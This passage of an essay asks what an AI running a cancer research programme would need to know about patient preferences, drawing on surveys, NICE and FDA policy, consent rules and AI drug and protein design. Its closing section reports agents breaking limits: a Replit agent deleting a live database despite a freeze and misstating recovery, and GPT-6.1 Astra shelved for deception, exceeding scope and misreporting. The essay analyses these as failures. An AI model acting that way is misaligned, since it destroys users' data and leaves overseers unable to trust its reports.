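None of these experiments had an agent search through thousands of plans for one that a model of human approval would accept, which is where Yudkowsky expected such models to fail. Researchers could test this with today's systems by having one AI search for research plans that another AI rates as acceptable, then showing people the winning plans mixed with plans the second AI had approved without any search. If people objected to more of the winning plans, the search would have been finding the second AI's mistakes, and a longer search would probably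 find worse ones.

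## Surveys of the costs people accept for a cure

Medical researchers have been asking patients for decades how much toxicity they will accept, so an AI running the cancer programme wouldn't have to guess this from ordinary text. In a 1990 BMJ study, Slevin and colleagues described a harsh course of chemotherapy and asked people how much good it would have to do before they would accept it. They asked 100 patients with newly diagnosed tumours at a London hospital who might soon face the real decision, 100 matched people without cancer, and more than 1,200 doctors and nurses.

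| Smallest benefit that would make harsh chemotherapy worthwhile (median) | Cancer patients | Doctors and nurses | People without cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a cure | 1% | 10–50% | 50% |
| Extra life | 12 months | 12–24 months | 24–60 months |
| Chance of relief from symptoms | 10% | 50–75% | 75% |

The patients may have been willing to accept an even smaller chance of cure, since 53% of them chose 1%, the lowest chance on the questionnaire. Fifty patients answered again three months after starting treatment, and their answers hadn't changed significantly, so inexperience with chemotherapy probably doesn't explain the result.

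An AI that learned from healthy people's preferences would reject a drug with a 5% chance of a cure, although most of the cancer patients surveyed would have taken it. An AI that learned from oncologists would judge patients' preferences more accurately, but would still get them wrong.

Later studies don't all agree. *Cancer patients, doctors and nurses vary in their willingness* (1995) surveyed 98 patients, 42 healthy people and 181 doctors and nurses on a similar question, and this time the patients and the surgical nurses were the most reluctant. *The outweigh of toxicity versus risk of recurrence for adjuvant interferon therapy* also found German melanoma patients more reluctant than doctors. To accept severe side effects, the 130 patients wanted on average a 70% chance of being free of melanoma after five years, while the 108 doctors wanted 54%. *Preferences of physicians for treatment-related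 toxicity vs. recurrence in melanoma (GERMELATOX-A)* found a smaller gap in the same direction for newer drugs.

Zhang, He and colleagues (2023), in *Differences between physician and patient preferences for cancer treatments*, reviewed 37 studies and concluded that patients were generally willing to accept more risk or less benefit than doctors, but the individual results vary a lot. To avoid major surgery for rectal cancer, patients in one study would accept a 20% chance of the tumour growing back locally, while doctors would accept only 5%. But in a study of endometrial cancer, patients wanted a larger improvement in survival than doctors did before adding chemotherapy to radiotherapy (ten percentage points rather than five).

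Some of this variation probably comes from what patients would face without the treatment. Slevin's patients still had their tumours. The melanoma patients were considering extra treatment after surgery to stop the cancer coming back, and could more easily do without it. This difference can't explain all of the variation, because the 1995 questionnaire was much like Slevin's. An AI could read all of these studies and still be unable to predict whether the next group of patients will be bolder or more cautious than their doctors.

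### Choosing between imaginary treatments

People find it hard to name the smallest benefit they would accept. Most newer studies use discrete choice experiments, in which people only say which of two or more imaginary treatments they prefer. The treatments differ in a few features, such as survival, toxicity and the number of hospital visits. Researchers vary these features between questions and estimate from the answers how much weight people give each one.

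Suppose the answers fit a score in which each month of survival adds 0.10 and severe toxicity subtracts 0.60. Dividing 0.60 by 0.10 shows that people would give up six months of life to avoid severe toxicity. The usual model is the formula that Jeon and colleagues use for learning from choices, with $\beta$ set to 1, so an AI built their way could use the survey answers directly. The model also predicts how often people will choose one treatment over another. If a mild drug gives ten months of survival, people would choose a severely toxic drug over it 45% of the time if the toxic drug gives 14 months, 50% if it gives 16, and 69% if it gives 24.

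Lansbergen, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Patient preferences for pancreatic cancer treatment (PERSEUS)*, ran such an experiment with 227 Dutch patients, 165 with early-stage and 62 with late-stage disease. Each question offered a choice between two treatments and basic care, which would relieve symptoms without prolonging life. Patients in both groups cared most about life expectancy.

For early-stage patients, increasing the life added from 6 to 24 months raised a treatment's score by 8.31 points, or about 0.46 a month. A clear loss of daily functioning lowered the score by 2.61 points, going from slightly better to slightly worse stomach and bowel complaints lowered it by 0.83, and a 60% chance of complications that need a hospital stay lowered it by 1.83. A treatment with all three drawbacks would therefore have to add about 11.5 months of life to be worth it to these patients. Late-stage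 patients would accept a somewhat milder set of drawbacks for 4.7 more months of life.

On average, the patients strongly preferred treatment to basic care, but they differed widely. If their preferences follow a bell curve, the estimates imply that about one early-stage patient in ten would choose basic care over a typical treatment. The share may be higher among patients in general, because most respondents had already had some treatment against the cancer itself, whereas most Dutch people with pancreatic cancer get none, often because they are too frail. Lansbergen and colleagues expect that this biased the results towards treatment. An AI would need to know who hadn't answered the survey as well as what the respondents said.

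Averages are even less useful when some people won't accept any trade-off. In *Quantifying Preferences for CAR‐T Compared to Standard of Care*, Sutphin, LeBlanc and colleagues (2025) surveyed 176 Americans with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. CAR-T therapy alters a patient's own immune cells to attack the cancer. It may give patients years without further treatment, but its main dangers come in the first few months.

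About 65% of the sample traded benefits against risks. They would accept up to an 8% risk of dying from a treatment that gave them two more years without a relapse, with only minor limits on their daily activities and no risk of severe complications. Another 28% looked only at the risk of death and would not accept an increase for any benefit on offer. The remaining 7% seemed to answer at random. A drug with a 5% risk of death would suit the first group and be unacceptable to the second, and an AI could not tell from the average of their answers which kind of patient it was dealing with. *Population Preferences for Treatment in Life-Limiting Illness* describes two other studies that found similar divisions. One found three groups of cancer patients, who favoured palliative care, longer life or a compromise between them, and the other found four groups.

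How many people really refuse to trade is much less certain. Only ten of the 176 patients chose the lower risk of death in all eight questions, though 51% did so in at least six. An earlier version of the statistical analysis put 53% of patients in the group that seemed to care only about this risk, but the final version put 28% there. Sutphin and colleagues also couldn't rule out that some patients looked only at the risk of death to avoid the effort of weighing everything. An AI can't reliably tell from eight answers whether a patient has a firm limit or was simplifying the questions.

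### What the answers depend on

Choice experiments have a clear advantage over watching what patients do because they state the odds, which patients often get wrong when making real decisions. *Expectations of outcomes in patients with colorectal cancer* reports that patients tend to overestimate the benefits of chemotherapy, and that in one study only a third recognised that theirs offered no chance of a cure. Everyone in a choice experiment is given the same numbers, but not everyone understands them. In the myeloma survey, 43% of patients got at least one of the eight comprehension questions wrong.

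The drawback of this control is that the answers have no consequences for anyone. Most of the myeloma patients had already had their first treatment, so Sutphin and colleagues asked them what would be best for a newly diagnosed friend. The researchers acknowledge that people facing the real decision might choose differently.

Patients' answers also depend on what a survey mentions. Goldshtein and Kartolo, in *Abstracts of the 2024 Canadian Association of Medical Oncologists Annual Scientific Meeting*, asked 36 melanoma patients about treatment after surgery. 63% would consider treatment to delay a relapse if its effect on survival was unknown. Only 20% were still interested if it wouldn't prolong their lives and had a 10–15% risk of severe toxicity. The drop is reasonable, since the second question describes a worse treatment, but an AI could be badly wrong if it took answers to the first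 question as permission for the second treatment. *Patient Preferences in Breast Cancer*, a review of many such studies, concludes that the results depend heavily on which features the researchers included.

The researchers choose the list of features, as the designers did in most of the formal results. Lansbergen and colleagues chose theirs after a literature review and interviews with experts, but some patients still complained that it left out pain, their state of mind and the chance of a cure. Researchers can't easily fix this by lengthening the list, because people can compare only so many features at once.

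Surveys cover only features that somebody has thought of, but their results can still apply to a new kind of treatment. The myeloma survey called its options Treatment A and Treatment B and described them by their effects, so its results should apply roughly to any treatment with the same effects. If the AI designs a drug that works in an entirely new way but whose only drawback is a 3% risk of death, those results already give it some idea of how patients will see the drug. They are less useful for a virus that cures the patient and then spreads to her family, because no survey has measured how much people value avoiding that spread.

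### What a health service will pay

A drug can be worth its side effects to everyone who takes it and still cost more than a health service will pay. In England, NICE had long used a normal limit of £20,000 to £30,000 per quality-adjusted life year. NICE (2026) announced in April that the limit is now £25,000 to £35,000. DIA Global Forum's *NICE Methods Changes* (2026) explains how the old range worked. A drug had to cost less than the lower figure to be recommended for routine use. For drugs between the two figures, NICE also considered factors such as how innovative the drug was and how uncertain the evidence. Drugs above the upper figure didn't count as cost-effective.

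Suppose a new cancer drug gives patients eight extra months at 75% of full health, which is half a QALY. The table shows what happens at three prices if NICE uses the new range in the same way.

| Extra cost per patient | Cost per QALY | Old limit, £20,000–£30,000 | New limit, £25,000–£35,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| £11,000 | £22,000 | Depends on other factors | Passes |
| £16,000 | £32,000 | Fails | Depends on other factors |
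| £19,000 | £38,000 | Fails | Fails |

The higher limit gives the drug some chance of approval at £16,000, where it previously had none, although nothing about the drug or its patients has changed. NICE expects to approve three to five more medicines a year because of the increase.

The result also depends on how bad people think the side effects are. If they rate life on this drug at 60% of full health instead of 75%, the eight months are worth 0.4 QALYs. At £16,000, the drug then costs £40,000 per QALY, which exceeds both limits. To get these percentages, NICE uses surveys in which patients report how they are doing in five areas, such as pain and mobility, and members of the public judge how bad each combination of problems would be.

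So the public's view of illness affects which treatments patients can get, and Slevin's figures suggest that patients may not share that view. There is a case for using the public's view, since the public pays. But an AI planning the programme would need to know both the public's values, to predict whether the health service will buy a drug, and the patient's own, to advise her whether to take it.

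The recent increase in NICE's cost-effectiveness limit is a reason to doubt that an AI could treat the limit as evidence of what people in England value. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *NICE cost-effectiveness thresholds increased as UK strikes trade deal with United States* says that the increase was the first formal one since NICE began work in 1999. The higher limit for very rare diseases did not change. An AI that inferred from the increase that people in England had come to care more about health would be ignoring the trade deal. NICE says that the level of spending is a matter for the elected government.

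The AI can still obey the limit without treating it as a measure of what people value. A limit set by an accountable government can be used in a task specification even if it doesn't match anyone's preferences. But the AI can't extend it to anything else, such as by taking £35,000 per QALY as the price at which the English would accept a laboratory accident.

American regulators use preference data more directly, though they don't set a price. In March 2026, the FDA published final guidance on patient preference information, which it defines as evidence of the "relative desirability or acceptability to patients" of different options. Submitting this evidence is voluntary, as Gebben explains in *Incorporating Voluntary Patient Preference Information over the Total Product Life Cycle*. The guidance covers medical devices, not drugs. In an early example, the FDA considered a survey about obesity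 treatments when it weighed the benefits and risks of a new device.

The 2016 version dealt mainly with the decision made after a company had its clinical results. The new version also covers earlier stages, so a company can ask patients which outcomes a trial should measure before it designs the trial. The information is most valuable to an AI directing research at these earlier stages. If patients won't accept a 10% risk of death for two more years without a relapse, the AI should know that before it spends five years on the drug. The FDA still makes the final decision, and treats the survey as evidence alongside the clinical results.

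### Why consent is missing from the surveys

Zhang and colleagues counted 142 features across 24 choice experiments, including 63 side effects, 39 health benefits, 25 aspects of how patients get the treatment and five kinds of cost. None of the features concerns consent, laboratory animals or people who live near a laboratory. An AI that learned only from these surveys would know a fair amount about side effects such as nausea, but it would not know whether it may treat someone who has said no.

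Researchers reasonably leave consent out of these surveys, because patients would be free to refuse any of the treatments described. Adding it as a feature might be worse than having no data, because choice experiments are designed to estimate how much of one thing people would give up for another, and so would treat consent as something to trade. Suppose the answers implied that being treated without consent is as bad as losing 30 months of life. An AI is considering a trial on 1,000 unwilling people that would bring forward a cure and give 100,000 patients five more years each. It would calculate a loss equivalent to 30,000 months of life and a gain of six million, and go ahead with the trial.

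The first principle of the Nuremberg Code, which American judges issued in 1947 after trying Nazi doctors, is that the subject's voluntary consent is absolutely essential. Under current American rules for clinical trials, researchers must explain the purpose, risks and alternatives, and volunteers can leave at any time without penalty.

The consent requirement has exceptions for people who can't consent for themselves. Parents can give permission for a child. Researchers can also test emergency treatments on unconscious patients, but only if the patients' lives are in danger, existing treatments are unproven or unsatisfactory, there is no time to get consent, and the researchers have consulted the community beforehand. Researchers may not override an adult's refusal, however much others would benefit.

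Patients can refuse ordinary treatment even when every survey suggests they should want it. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, point to American court cases that helped to secure patients' right to refuse in advance even life-sustaining treatment.

This right also reduces how much the AI has to know. The AI doesn't have to predict whether a particular myeloma patient will accept any risk of death, as long as she gets accurate figures and decides for herself. It can use the surveys to judge which treatments enough people would choose to make them worth developing, and each patient can then accept or refuse them according to her own preferences. But a patient's consent doesn't cover effects on her neighbours, who haven't been asked to agree.

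### Predicting one patient's choice

When patients can't decide for themselves, somebody has to predict what they would have wanted. In most American states, doctors turn to a relative. To test how well relatives predict, researchers have described imaginary situations to patients, asked what treatment they would want, and had a relative guess the answers. Shalowitz and colleagues report that relatives were right about 68% of the time across 16 studies with 2,595 pairs of patients and relatives. Relatives the patient had chosen did no better than those who would have been assigned by law. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* gives a similar median of 71%.

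Shalowitz and colleagues then tried a simple rule based on what most Americans want. It predicts that a patient will want life-saving treatment if she has at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards. On the scenarios they could use for a comparison, which were easier than average, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and relatives were right 78.4% of the time.

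That result is encouraging for anyone who hopes to keep a task specification short, but how much people agree depends on the question. Most people agree about permanent coma, but there is much less agreement about how many months of life are worth a loss of daily functioning.

More recently, researchers have tested statistical models and language models:

| Predictor | What it had to predict | Correct |
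|---|---|---|
| Model trained on data from 1,811 Swiss respondents | Whether someone would want resuscitation | Up to 70.6% |
| GPT-4, given 28 of a patient's earlier answers | Choice between two cancer treatments | 70.5% |
| GPT-4, given five earlier answers | Choice between two kidney transplant options | 80.0% |
| Small neural network, fitted to 20 of a person's answers | Moral choices about who gets a kidney | 82.4% |

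The percentages aren't comparable because some of the questions are easier than others. The Swiss model, from *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), predicted respondents' preferences more accurately than their own partners did. Its accuracy still needs to be compared with a baseline. If 65% of people want resuscitation, for example, a program that predicts yes for everyone will be right 65% of the time without using any information about individuals.

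In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 could predict patients' choices between cancer treatments that differed in survival, health limitations and cost. Given five of a patient's earlier answers, it was right 53% of the time, barely better than tossing a coin. With ten it reached 64%, and further answers helped less and less. It did best when the treatments were very different, which is when a doctor would least need help.

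GPT-4 did better on questions about kidneys. *CAN AI LEARN PATIENT PREFERENCES?*, by Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues, reports that it was 75.5% accurate when given one earlier answer and 80.0% accurate when given five. Since the four extra answers added so little, most of the accuracy probably came from what patients have in common. GPT-4's stated confidence averaged 76% with one answer and about 79% with five, close to its actual accuracy. This matters for an AI that has to decide when to ask, but a close match on average doesn't show that its confidence was right in each case.

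The patients in both GPT-4 studies were synthetic. Cheng and colleagues generated them from statistical summaries of real people's answers, so they had no preferences beyond the features in the survey. Real patients could be harder to predict because their preferences may also depend on experiences such as watching a parent die on a ventilator.

*Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) reports worse results for language models. Twenty examples of a person's choices did little or nothing to help the models predict that person's next choice. A small neural network that learned from the same examples was right 82.4% of the time, or 76.1% when the task allowed for indecision. The examples therefore contained enough information, but the language models failed to use it. The GPT-4 results suggest that not all language models fail this way, but an AI with general knowledge of people won't necessarily learn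 from a particular person's choices.

Better data may help. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, propose training a language model on a patient's writing or other information about them. They cite a study outside medicine in which a model that used interviews predicted people's attitudes with about 85% accuracy, close to how consistently people repeat their own answers two weeks later. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* argues that such personal models face the dilemma in its title. The objection has some force, since a model can learn little about a patient who left no record of her views, and doctors may not need one if she left clear instructions. But many patients probably fall in between, with years of letters and messages that give some evidence of their views but no clear instructions.

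Nobody can fully check these predictions because, as Earp and colleagues point out, the patient may never recover, and if she does, the illness may have changed her mind. Researchers have to test the models by giving imaginary scenarios to people who are well enough to answer, but Slevin's results show how much the answers of healthy and ill people can differ.

For the cancer programme, accuracy of 70% or 80% is good enough to estimate how many people would volunteer for a trial, but far too low to enrol them without asking. In a trial with 1,000 patients, a model that was right 80% of the time would misjudge 200 of them. In the earlier calculation of when to ask, an AI that stood to lose 200 points from a mistake needed to be 99.5% sure before acting alone.

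Greater accuracy might not be enough either. Shalowitz and colleagues say research is needed on whether patients care more about which decisions get made or about who makes them. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 people who had made decisions for a patient. Of these, 21 supported the idea of a prediction tool, but interviewees commonly thought that relatives should control how the decision is made. Some worried that hospitals would use the predictions to deny expensive care.

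Earp and colleagues discuss a suggestion that would avoid part of this problem. While the patient is still well, the model drafts her instructions for a time when she can't decide, and she corrects and approves the draft. The model can then get a fifth of her wishes wrong without doing much harm, as long as she reads the draft carefully.

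## What working AI systems show

Companies have already given AI systems parts of the cancer programme, and some have published what they asked for and what the systems produced. These accounts give an idea of how fully a task must be specified in practice, at least for work done before any patient takes part.

### A new use for an existing drug

The immune system can miss a tumour whose cells display too few protein fragments on their surface. A drug that increased this display, called antigen presentation, might help immune cells find the tumour. *How a Gemma model helped discover a new potential cancer therapy pathway* (Azizi and Perozzi, 2025) describes how researchers at Google and Yale looked for such a drug with C2S-Scale, a model for analysing single cells that Google built on one of its language models.

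The researchers asked for a very specific kind of drug, one that would boost antigen presentation only where interferon, an immune signalling protein, was already present at levels too low to work alone. They also designed the search, giving the model data from patient samples, in which tumour and immune cells still interacted, and from cell lines with no immune system around them. The model then predicted the effects of more than 4,000 drugs in both settings. Between 10% and 30% of the drugs it picked were already known from the literature. Among the picks that were not was silmitasertib, which blocks an enzyme called CK2.

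The researchers then tried silmitasertib on human neuroendocrine cells, a type that was not in the model's training data. The drug did nothing by itself, and a low dose of interferon had a modest effect. Together they raised antigen presentation by about 50%. Teams at Yale are now studying the mechanism and testing more of the model's predictions.

C2S-Scale needed almost no knowledge of what people want. Azizi and Perozzi explain the interferon requirement as a way to steer the search towards conditions found in patients, not as a limit on side effects. People chose the goal and the drugs to consider, picked a prediction and tested it. They will also decide whether the idea reaches patients.

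Antigen presentation is a proxy objective, since a drug could double it without lengthening anyone's life. Using a proxy does little harm in a search like this one, because somebody will later test whether the drug lengthens lives. Azizi and Perozzi describe a laboratory success with one drug, which doesn't show how often the model's predictions are right.

### Sixteen thousand words of instructions

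Anthropic gave its models much more freedom in *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026). Two Claude models designed small proteins to stick to a target protein, and nobody told them where on the target the new protein should attach or what it should look like. Many drugs work by sticking to a protein and blocking it. The 16 targets included PD-L1, which tumours use to hold off immune cells, and EGFR, which drives the growth of some cancers.

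| What people decided | What Claude decided |
|---|---|
| Which proteins to target | Which part of each protein to aim for |
| A budget of $10,000 and 24 hours for one target, or $50,000 and 48 hours for 14 | How to divide the money and time |
| Which websites and accounts Claude could use | Which of the permitted design programs to rely on most |
| That it should deliver 30 designs per target, within a range of sizes | The designs and their ranking |
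| To have the designs made and tested | When to try to improve a design further |

While Claude worked, a human operator approved access requests that had no scientific content and restarted crashed sessions. Two outside laboratories then made the proteins exactly as Claude delivered them and measured whether they stuck, without knowing how Claude had ranked them.

Of 1,320 designs, 354 (27%) bound their targets. Claude's first choice for a target bound 49% of the time. Results ranged from 72 successes in 90 attempts on one target to none in 90 on another. Shanehsazzadeh left out one of the 16 targets because the protein clumped and spoiled the measurements.

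The published data also include the failures, which makes this better evidence than a single success. The comparison with human designers depends on how the results are counted. Adaptyv Bio, one of the two laboratories, runs protein design competitions and wrote that Claude beat the success rates in all of them, especially when Adaptyv looked at each run separately. Shanehsazzadeh pooled the runs and found that Claude did better in four of six competitions.

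Claude's instructions ran to about 16,000 words, of which only about 5,500 dealt with the science. The rest covered how to pace the spending, supervise subordinate agents, check results before reporting them and decide when to report. Much of this specifies the task, and none of it is moral philosophy. For example, Anthropic excluded several well-known design programs because of their licences, and an agent whose only goal was to make proteins bind would have had no reason to avoid them.

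The researchers revised the management sections by trial and error over a series of test campaigns until Claude reliably worked for the full 24 or 48 hours and spent its budget as they intended. A bad set of instructions wasted some computing time, and they could write a better one the next day. Nobody could refine the instructions for a clinical trial this way, because patients would be enrolled in the failed versions. Two days of designing proteins also took 16,000 words of instructions, which is a little discouraging, although a longer programme could reuse many of them.

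OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026) describes a similar task with less help from specialised software. The models worked out the shapes and sequences by reasoning and writing ordinary code. The five targets again included PD-L1 (Faisal, *OpenAI Says GPT-6 Can Design Proteins*, 2026). Onava, a partner company, made 322 of the small proteins, and 35 bound their targets. A Japanese summary, oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026), gives counts ranging from 18 for an inflammation protein called IL-17A to one for a receptor called TrkA, with five for PD-L1. In another experiment, the models redesigned the part of an antibody that grips its target, and 70% of 182 designs worked.

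People still set the targets, Onava did the laboratory work, and OpenAI used specialised programs to help choose which proteins to make. According to oaoage, later tests will check whether the proteins stick to the wrong things, stay stable, have a useful biological effect and are safe.

Human preferences begin to matter in these later tests, when somebody has to decide whether a protein is safe enough. Both companies' systems didn't need to know those preferences because their work ended with a list of designs. Even Claude, which had the most freedom, worked for at most two days at a time, a very small part of a cancer programme.

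### When a designed drug reaches patients

EXS-21546 got much further, with tests in people beginning in 2021. Exscientia, a British company, designed it with the help of AI to block a receptor through which tumours suppress immune cells. The company wanted a molecule that would hit few other receptors, to limit side effects in the rest of the body, and that would mostly stay out of the brain, to avoid psychological ones. People's dislike of side effects thus went into the design as two chemical requirements, which the software could meet without any information about the reasons for that dislike.

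In October 2023, Exscientia announced that it was winding down the trial. It expected that a suitable therapeutic index, the margin between a dose that helps and a dose that does too much harm, would be hard to reach. The AI had produced a molecule worth testing, but people decided that its likely benefits and harms did not justify continuing. Earlier, regulators and ethics committees had to approve the research, and each volunteer had to agree to take part.

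The melanoma vaccine from Moderna and Merck leaves more of the decisions to software. For each patient, an algorithm analyses the tumour's mutations and picks up to 34 for the vaccine to target. Regulators judge the procedure as a whole rather than each patient's recipe, by whether patients who get vaccines made this way relapse less often. People can hand over thousands of decisions like this when the decisions are similar and someone can count the results, but the decisions in directing a research programme mostly differ from one another, and some come up only once.

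Current practice is fairly close to Drexler's division of research into separate jobs, partly because the law requires it. An AI can propose any drug, but it can't give the drug to anyone, even when it does nearly all of the searching.

### Whether intelligence is the main obstacle

All of this checking takes years, which is one reason some doctors doubt that smarter machines would bring a cure much sooner. Emilia Javorsky, a physician who directs a programme at the Future of Life Institute, argued this in her essay *How AI Can and Can't Cure Cancer* and in an interview with the Center for Humane Technology.

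She points out that, by some estimates, the doubling time of medical knowledge has fallen from 50 years in the 1950s to 73 days now, yet the number of new treatments has stayed roughly flat. There are also more trained scientists than laboratory places for them. If a shortage of intelligence were holding medicine back, she argues, patients should have seen more benefit by now.

The first obstacle on her list is a lack of data. AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins, learned from structures that scientists had spent decades adding to a public database. Nobody has a comparable record of how cancers develop in people. Another is that more than 90% of the drugs that cure mice fail in humans. Trials usually have to follow patients for five or six years, and an AI that invents drugs faster doesn't create more patients to test them on. Even a drug that works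 may never reach patients if it can't make money, as has happened with several new antibiotics.

Javorsky is enthusiastic about AI for reading mammograms, predicting toxicity and making treatments more cheaply, but she credits specialised models trained on carefully chosen data rather than general systems like ChatGPT. The protein experiments count against her preference for specialised models, since they used GPT-6 and Claude, both general systems. The experiments fit her point about data well, because protein structure is one of the few areas of biology with excellent data.

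Her argument from the growth of knowledge is weaker. Research papers can accumulate without anyone understanding them, and an AI that could read them all might supply the missing understanding. She also compares the $540 billion or more that companies are spending on advanced AI in 2026 with the $7.2 billion budget of the US National Cancer Institute. But investors who gave up on AI wouldn't necessarily put their money into cancer research.

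Dario Amodei had already answered some of this in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, which predicted that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten. He agrees that experiments, missing data and human institutions limit what intelligence can do, especially at first. But he thinks that a small number of discoveries, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR, account for much of the progress in biology, and that more talented researchers could have made many of them sooner. He also argues that trials are slow largely because most drugs help only slightly, and small effects take many patients to detect.

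His point about trials is easy to check with the standard formula for comparing two groups of patients. If a share $p_1$ of patients survive on the old treatment and $p_2$ on the new one, the number needed in each group is about

$$n = 7.85 \times \frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_2 - p_1)^2} .$$

This gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. Suppose 20% of patients now survive for five years. The last column of the table shows how likely the trial is to include at least one death caused by the new drug if it also kills one patient in 500.

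| Five-year survival on the new drug | Patients needed in total | Chance that the trial includes a death from the drug |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | About 2,180 | 89% |
| 30% | About 580 | 44% |
| 40% | About 160 | 15% |
| 60% | About 40 | 4% |

Amodei is right that a trial of a much better drug would need far fewer patients, which would ease one of the shortages Javorsky describes. It wouldn't shorten the five years by itself. Doctors could instead measure one-year survival or a marker in the blood, and Javorsky wants AI to find more such markers. But these are proxy objectives, like tumour shrinkage.

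Small trials also reveal less about rare harms. Someone with an 80% chance of dying within five years would probably accept an undiscovered one-in-500 risk to raise their chance of survival by 40 percentage points, but a healthy person taking a drug to prevent cancer might not accept the same risk. If AI makes trials smaller, somebody will still have to decide how much undiscovered risk is acceptable for each kind of patient, because a better understanding of biology won't settle that question.

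Because suitable patients are scarce, someone must also decide which drugs to test. Suppose an AI offers 100 promising drugs and there are enough patients to test ten. The choice depends partly on which drugs are likely to work, but also on whether to favour common cancers over rare ones, children over old people, or long shots over small improvements. If the AI ranks the drugs and a committee tests the top ten, the AI has made most of that choice, though the committee might think it had only taken technical advice. Claude's protein rankings did not carry this risk, because a laboratory wrongs nobody by skipping the 29th design.

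An AI that learned to make this choice by watching the health system could also learn the wrong lesson. As Javorsky says, American hospitals often earn more by giving more care, whether or not it helps, so the AI could easily conclude that people value extra treatment for its own sake. It would have the same difficulty with the abandoned antibiotics, because from sales alone they look like drugs nobody wanted.

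### Agents that broke the limits they were given

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with an AI agent made by Replit. He had told the agent not to change anything without his permission, but it deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies. It then told him he couldn't recover the data, but he tried and succeeded.

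Lemkin had stated the limit, so he didn't need to explain why people dislike losing their data. In later messages the agent acknowledged the freeze and wrote that it had panicked. That explanation is weak evidence of why it acted, because a language model can produce one by rereading the conversation. The messages do confirm that the agent had access to the instruction, but it is uncertain whether it understood that its command would erase live data. If it didn't, it lacked a fact about the computer system, and more information about Lemkin's wishes wouldn't have helped.

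Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. He announced that the company would separate test databases from live ones and add a mode in which the agent could plan but not change anything. Both measures make this mistake harder to commit, whatever caused it, without teaching the agent anything about what users want.

A newer case involves a much more capable model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to release in October 2026. OpenAI designed it to carry out more complex tasks without human help, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). On 28 September, the company confirmed that it wouldn't release the model. Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and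 was willing to go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back.

Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* that GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, which tested whether it stayed within the scope people had authorised and whether it accurately reported what it had done. Gangwar (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, adds in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that the model failed to follow instructions in internal testing.

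OpenAI had built this model to need less supervision, but it was less fit to work unsupervised than its predecessor. "Worse than its predecessor" could mean a little worse or a lot, but either way, developers can't count on an AI getting better at respecting limits as it gets better at its work. In the cancer programme, an agent like this might design an excellent trial and then open patient records that the ethics board had told it not to open.

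The remedy depends on whether such an agent misjudges its limits or ignores them. If it doesn't know that the records are off limits, somebody can tell it, which worked well in the tests by Huang and colleagues. If it knows the limit but doesn't realise that a certain file contains patient records, it needs better information about the files, or the habit of asking. If it knows both and opens the file anyway, telling it more about people's preferences won't help, and developers have to change how they train it, block its access or decline to release it.

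An agent that breaks a rule by accident has no reason to hide it, so a pattern of concealment suggests that it could tell people would object. A single false statement is much weaker evidence. The Replit agent was wrong about whether Lemkin could recover his data, but it may not have been trying to deceive him.

These cases don't show how common such failures are. Lemkin described his in public, but if other agents obeyed similar freezes, few people would have thought that worth reporting. Agents may also have broken limits without anyone noticing, particularly if their own reports were the only record. The reported successes are biased the other way, since a company has less reason to announce a failed search for a cancer drug.

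Inaccurate reporting may be the more serious of the two faults in GPT-6.1 Astra. People can often undo an unauthorised action if they hear about it, but a false report can hide that action and later ones. A board that stops trials when too many patients die needs an accurate count of deaths. Anthropic's protein experiment avoided this problem by having outside laboratories test the designs and measure the results. A trial could do the same by having hospitals report deaths and severe reactions directly to the board rather than through the agent. This works only for things people have decided in advance to count, so the board still wouldn't have learned about an extra laboratory or an opened file.
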